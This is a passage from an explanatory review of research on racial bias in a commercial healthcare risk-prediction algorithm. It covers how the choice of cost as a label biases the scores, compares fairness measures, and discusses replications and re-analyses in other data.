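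The condition count also differed strongly by race among equally healthy patients, with an estimate of 0.453, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Boeschoten and colleagues treat a positive estimate as a higher value for White patients when they discuss cost, but their table caption defines it as a higher value for Black patients. If the discussion is right, White patients have more recorded conditions than equally healthy Black patients, as would be expected if Black patients were under-diagnosed. If the caption is right, the count overstates Black patients' needs. The discussion is more likely to be right, because the caption's definition would also mean that Black patients cost more than equally healthy White patients, contrary to both papers' main findings. Allowing for these differences did not make the risk scores any fairer than the basic latent variable model had.

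In practice, the proposal is close to the fix that Obermeyer and colleagues tried with the manufacturer, when they combined predictions of health and cost in one index. They do not appear to have published a reply to the Utrecht re-analysis or later ones.

### Methods for choosing a label

Results from a more recent method, AEquity, favor the condition count. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions as labels. They describe their data as public and deidentified. The hospital's real records are confidential, so they presumably used the released synthetic data.

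AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's record and then reconstructs it. The method tracks how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the network trains on more patients' records, and uses this to estimate how much data the network needs for each group. If it needs very different amounts for the Black and White patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label is probably selecting different kinds of patients in each group.

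Gulamali and colleagues needed only 1,024 patients, half of them Black, for this comparison. With total cost as the label, the two high-risk groups differed by 0.47 on AEquity's logarithmic scale, so one required about 1.4 times as much data as the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant difference. With the number of active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant differences, though the difference was smallest with the condition count.

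This ranking is hard to reconcile with the Utrecht results, where avoidable cost was among the measures least affected by race and the condition count was among the most affected. The methods measure different things. Boeschoten and colleagues estimated how each measure relates to an inferred level of health, while AEquity compares how varied the selected patients' records are. A model can learn equally easily from two groups' records even if one group is sicker, and AEquity cannot detect a condition that is missing from the records. Its result supports preferring the count to total cost, but does little to show that the count measures need.

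In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) offers a formal test of whether an algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes better than an unacceptable one, such as race. The test recalibrates the algorithm's score for each outcome, then compares the prediction errors. Coston cites the 2019 study as motivation but applies the test to law school admissions and to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A model that predicted law students' first-year grades passed the test for gender but not for race. COMPAS did not pass for age or race, a result Coston treats as inconclusive.

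Anyone applying the test to the health algorithm would need to choose the unacceptable outcome carefully. In the law school data, 93% of students were White, so even an uninformative score, once recalibrated, could predict race with small errors by giving everyone a 93% chance of being White. Separate accuracy figures that don't depend on that percentage support Coston's concern about the law school model, but the hospital's sample was 88% White and would raise the same problem. High cost might be a better choice than race, since the complaint against the algorithm is that it predicts spending when it should predict illness. The test would still need at least one acceptable measure of illness for comparison, and it cannot show whether the condition count is good enough to be one.

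## Whether the finding holds under other fairness measures and in other data

Obermeyer and colleagues called the score biased because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. This tests calibration across groups, with health as the outcome. Researchers use several other tests of fairness, and the score appears to favor Black patients under one of the most familiar.

### Statistical parity

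Statistical parity holds when an algorithm selects the same share of each group. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of patient-years in the sample but 17.7% of those above the cutoff for automatic identification. If the cutoff picks out 3% of patient-years, the hospital identified about 4.5% of its Black patients and 2.8% of its White patients. The hospital would have had to take Black patients off the list to equalize the two rates.

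Statistical parity is a poor guide here because it ignores health. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions on average, so a program that accepted equal shares of both groups would probably turn away Black patients who were sicker than some of the White patients it accepted. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, write that in risk assessment statistical parity is often "neither feasible nor desirable". Mullainathan later co-wrote the 2019 study.

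### Equal error rates

A more serious alternative is equal error rates, which requires the false negative rate and the false positive rate to each be the same for Black and White patients. The false negative rate is the share of patients with truly high needs whom the algorithm misses, and the false positive rate is the share of the other patients whom it selects. Kleinberg and colleagues use a version for scores, which they call balance. It requires high-need patients to have the same average score in each group, and the other patients to do so as well.

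Balance and calibration sound like two ways of asking for the same thing, but they usually conflict. If a score is calibrated in the strict sense, 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 have high needs, whichever group they belong to. Each group's average score must then equal p, the share of its members with high needs. Let x be the average score of high-need patients and y the average score of everyone else. Balance makes x and y the same for both groups, so each group must satisfy

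p = p·x + (1 − p)·y

For given values of x and y, only one value of p solves this equation, unless x is 1 and y is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy all the fairness measures only if both groups have the same share of high-need patients or the algorithm predicts perfectly. Satisfying them approximately requires something close to one of these two conditions. Black patients in the hospital's sample were sicker on average, and no health forecast is perfect, so a developer has to choose which measures to satisfy.

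A gap like the one found in 2019 can appear even when an algorithm treats equally sick people alike. For example, an algorithm might be used on 100 Black patients, 40 of whom have high needs, and 100 White patients, 20 of whom do. If it flags 75% of the high-need patients and 25% of the others in each group, its error rates are equal. It would then flag 45 Black patients, of whom 30 (67%) have high needs, and 35 White patients, of whom 15 (43%) do. The flagged Black patients would be sicker as a group. An imprecise score will tend to produce this pattern whenever one group is sicker to begin with.

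The gap in health at equal scores therefore can't show, by itself, that equally sick patients got unequal scores. The spending data are better evidence. Black patients cost $1,801 less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an algorithm that forecasts cost will tend to rank them lower. According to Nature, the researchers first noticed the problem when routine checks showed that Black people generally had lower scores than equally sick White people. However, the main text of the paper gives no error rates by race, so the size of any difference in missed patients is unclear.

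Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration because it fits how hospitals use the score. A hospital has to act on a score before anyone knows how sick the patient will be. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that calibration matters in that position because, if the same score means different things in two groups, the decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. A hospital that knew about the 2019 result would have had reason to set a lower cutoff for Black patients.

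### Where the 46.5% comes from

The study's most widely quoted figure, the rise in the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers compared the active chronic conditions of a White patient above the cutoff and a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy.

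The simulation used the conditions on record for the year the score was supposed to forecast, which a hospital could not have known in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a sicker White patient below the cutoff never displaced a healthier Black patient above it. A real forecast misses many patients whose health is about to get worse, and when the researchers trained an algorithm to predict chronic conditions from the previous year's data, the Black share of patients above the cutoff reached only 26.7%.

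Converting the shares into selection rates, again assuming a cutoff that picks out 3% of patient-years, makes the difference easier to see:

| Ranking | Black share of selected patients | Black patients selected | White patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | 17.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Algorithm trained on chronic conditions | 26.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Simulated swaps | 46.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

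The paper's abstract overstates the result by presenting 46.5% as the percentage of Black patients "receiving additional help" once the disparity is gone. Both 17.7% and 46.5% describe automatic identification, and many identified patients never enrolled. The figure of 26.7% is more realistic for a hospital that wants to know what a new label would achieve. The direction of the finding is the same with any of these figures.

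### Two sources of the gap

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations that the example of 200 patients does not distinguish. Black patients might be concentrated among the kinds of patients for whom the score is wrong whatever their race, or the score might be wrong by different amounts for Black and White patients who are otherwise alike.

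They used the released synthetic data, which has 48,784 patient-years, 11% of them representing Black patients. Since the commercial score is not in units of illness, they first converted it into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the same number from 148 facts about the previous year, leaving out race and sex. They grouped patients whom the trees sorted in similar ways into five "pockets", which they tested on a separate 30% of the data.

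The converted score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions per patient-year against an actual 1.36, because its errors in different groups of patients cancelled out. It was too low by 0.78 conditions in a group with hypertension and many earlier illnesses, about a third of the total, and too high in the four healthier groups.

Overall, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients (interval 0.47 to 0.82, allowing for the audit's many comparisons), so its errors did not cancel out by race. Part of this gap arose because the hypertension pocket held 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones, which left Black patients more exposed to an error that affected everyone in it. Within that pocket, the score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. Two other pockets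 also had detectable racial gaps.

Modenesi and colleagues do not divide the 0.65 between the two sources, but a rough estimate is possible from their figures. Concentration in the hypertension pocket accounts for about 0.2, so most of the gap is within pockets. This estimate leaves out differences in how the groups are spread across the healthier pockets. Patients in the same pocket are also only broadly similar, so some of the remaining gap may reflect Black patients being sicker.

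The same audit supports changing the label. Modenesi and colleagues trained two more models, identical except that one predicted cost and the other predicted the number of chronic conditions. The model that predicted conditions had an overall Black-White gap of 0.13 conditions and no detectable gap in any pocket. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a comparison the 2019 paper did not make. The commercial score had a much smaller gap between the sexes, 0.11, so this error seems to depend on the particular cost model.

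### Other patients

All of the evidence above comes from one hospital. Optum, the algorithm's manufacturer, provided the first evidence from elsewhere when it found the same bias in its records of 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Changing the outcome the algorithm was trained to predict reduced that bias by 84%.

Optum's confirmation carries some weight because a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. But the size of the bias in its data is hard to judge because the paper does not report how many of the 3.7 million patients were Black. Without that number, readers cannot convert the 48,772 extra conditions Optum found among Black patients into a gap per patient and compare it with the hospital's gap of one condition at the cutoff. Optum's data also leave out Medicare patients, who made up more than a quarter of the hospital's sample.

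*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) looked for the same pattern in a government survey that represents the US population living outside institutions. The two IBM researchers trained a model to predict who would be in the top tenth for medical spending the following year. They gave it inputs including age, sex, race, diagnoses and people's ratings of their own health, but deliberately left out past spending.

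Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, Black people averaged 5.18 of the chronic conditions that the survey tracks and White people 4.89. The Black group spent about twice as many nights in hospital the following year, 2.58 against 1.32. The gap in conditions is about 6%, much smaller than the 26.3% gap at the hospital, and Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy report no margin of error for it. But here Black people also did worse on statistical parity, as the model selected 6.8% of them and 10.7% of White people.

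They could largely fix this without changing the label. They used reweighing, which gives some people in the training data more influence than others so that race and high spending are no longer associated. The retrained model selected 11% of Black people and 9.9% of White people, and the difference in conditions reversed slightly. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on high spenders and on everyone else, fell from almost 73% to a little over 71%. The Utrecht researchers' fairness correction to a cost model achieved much less, but they started from a wider gap and used a different method.

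### A vendor's test on Medicare patients

The main contrary result comes from Rode and Leida (2020), both at Milliman, an actuarial firm that sells its own risk scores. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, they applied the 2019 study's definition of bias to two of the firm's models and found no bias. Like the algorithm in the 2019 study, these models predict cost.

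Rode and Leida took a 5% sample of people in traditional Medicare, calculated scores from their 2016 claims and counted their chronic conditions in 2017. White patients averaged 72 years old and Black patients 66. The two groups were not comparable because people under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through disability. Rode and Leida therefore drew a random set of White patients with a spread of ages similar to that of the Black patients, which left 135,247 people in each group.

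In the top 5% of scores on the firm's machine-learning model, Black patients averaged 20.4 conditions and White patients 20.7, a difference of 1.4%. The differences in the top 1% and top 3% were smaller, and on the second model, a regression, none exceeded 0.3%. Two more random draws of White patients produced differences of up to 2.0%, with Black patients having more conditions in some comparisons and White patients in others. Without age matching, Black patients in the machine-learning model's top 5% had 4.8% fewer conditions than White patients.

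This is a vendor's test of its own product, and it included no blood pressure readings or laboratory results, so Rode and Leida could not compare severity. They acknowledge that undiagnosed illness would not appear in their counts. They also excluded anyone who was in hospice or had end-stage kidney disease in 2016, and anyone not covered for all of 2017, which removes people who died that year. These exclusions left out some of the sickest patients, and in the 2019 sample kidney failure was more than twice as common among Black patients. Still, the samples were large, and a gap as large as the hospital's 26.3% would have been hard to miss.

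### Whether accurate cost prediction must be biased

The 2019 paper's statement that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health" applies to groups in which Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. The sentence begins with "As a result" and follows the finding of that gap in spending. Milliman's result does not contradict it, because the Black patients in Milliman's matched sample did not cost less. They had 0.5% more conditions and cost 7% more, $978 a month against $915.

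Dividing average cost by average number of conditions gives a crude comparison of the three sets of patients. Each figure shows how Black patients differed from White patients in the same data:

| Data | Average conditions | Average cost | Cost per condition | Conditions among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues, one hospital | +58% | +12% | −29% | +26% (97th percentile) |
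| Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, national survey | −9% | −32% | −26% | +6% (top 10%) |
| Rode and Leida, Medicare | +0.5% | +7% | +6% | −0.8% and −0.1% (top 3%, two models) |

High-scoring Black patients were sicker in the two data sets where Black patients cost less per condition, but not in the third, as the 2019 explanation predicts. Three data sets can't prove that explanation, especially since they count different conditions and cover people of different ages.

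The claim is therefore wrong as a general law. Milliman's regression model predicted costs for Black and White patients to within 0.2% and left almost no racial gap in conditions. Its machine-learning model is a weaker counterexample because it overestimated Black patients' costs by 2% and underestimated White patients' by 3%, which slightly favored Black patients. Neither model shows that Black Medicare patients got the care they needed. If Black patients had more severe illnesses, they could cost more per condition and still receive too little treatment.

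Rode and Leida suggest another reason for their result. Their models do not use past costs and make little use of past procedures, so a patient who got less care last year does not automatically get a lower score. They did not test this explanation by adding past costs to the models. The national survey casts some doubt on it, because the model there also left out past spending, yet the Black people in its top group were still sicker. But that model used race as an input, so it could lower Black people's scores directly.

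### Leaving out past costs

In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) tested something close to Milliman's hypothesis by keeping cost as the label and changing only the inputs. Adding inputs can make a risk score worse when the label is a proxy. Developers usually assume that more inputs can only help, which is reasonable when the goal is to predict the label itself.

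Take two patients with the same diagnoses, one of whom spent more last year. The higher spending is a good sign of a larger bill next year, but it may say little about who is sicker. It may even point the wrong way, if the other patient has been going without care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let Y be need, Y′ cost, Z the input in question and X all the other inputs. For a model that is linear in Z, dropping Z improves the prediction of need if

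E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs

Dropping Z helps if, among patients who are alike in every other input, higher values of Z go with higher cost but lower need, or the reverse. It also helps if, among such patients, Z is related to cost but not to need.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models on the released synthetic data to predict the next year's costs. The larger model had 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model had 128, all describing current health. The researchers counted patients with at least three chronic conditions in the following year as high-need. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more high-need patients and more Black patients.

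A hospital that has only cost data could use this result immediately. The result also fits the 2019 argument, because the model with less information about spending tracked health better. But it can't show how much of the gain came from dropping past costs. The larger model included race, which the commercial algorithm never used, so removing past costs from that algorithm might help less.

### What the synthetic data cannot show

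Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, Modenesi and colleagues and the Utrecht team all used the same artificial records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had generated with a statistical package called synthpop because the law protects the real ones. Synthpop imitates the relationships between the original variables. If it captured a relationship poorly, a re-analysis may miss that relationship or get its size wrong, which seems most likely within small groups of patients. The artificial records also don't link the same patient's records across years, so confidence intervals calculated from them don't reflect the uncertainty in the original sample. Modenesi and colleagues state that their findings describe the released data, not the original population.

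These re-analyses show that other methods find the same pattern in a synthetic version of one hospital's records from 2013 to 2015. They don't test whether the pattern would appear among another hospital's patients, so their agreement is not replication.

There is confusion about how far the original researchers meant to generalize. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, writes that they "explicitly stated" that their findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical center and might not apply elsewhere. The main text of the 2019 paper contains no such statement. It describes the data as coming from one hospital, but stresses that the algorithm "is not unique", calls it "emblematic" of how the health sector predicts risk, and says that the same mechanisms of bias probably operate elsewhere.
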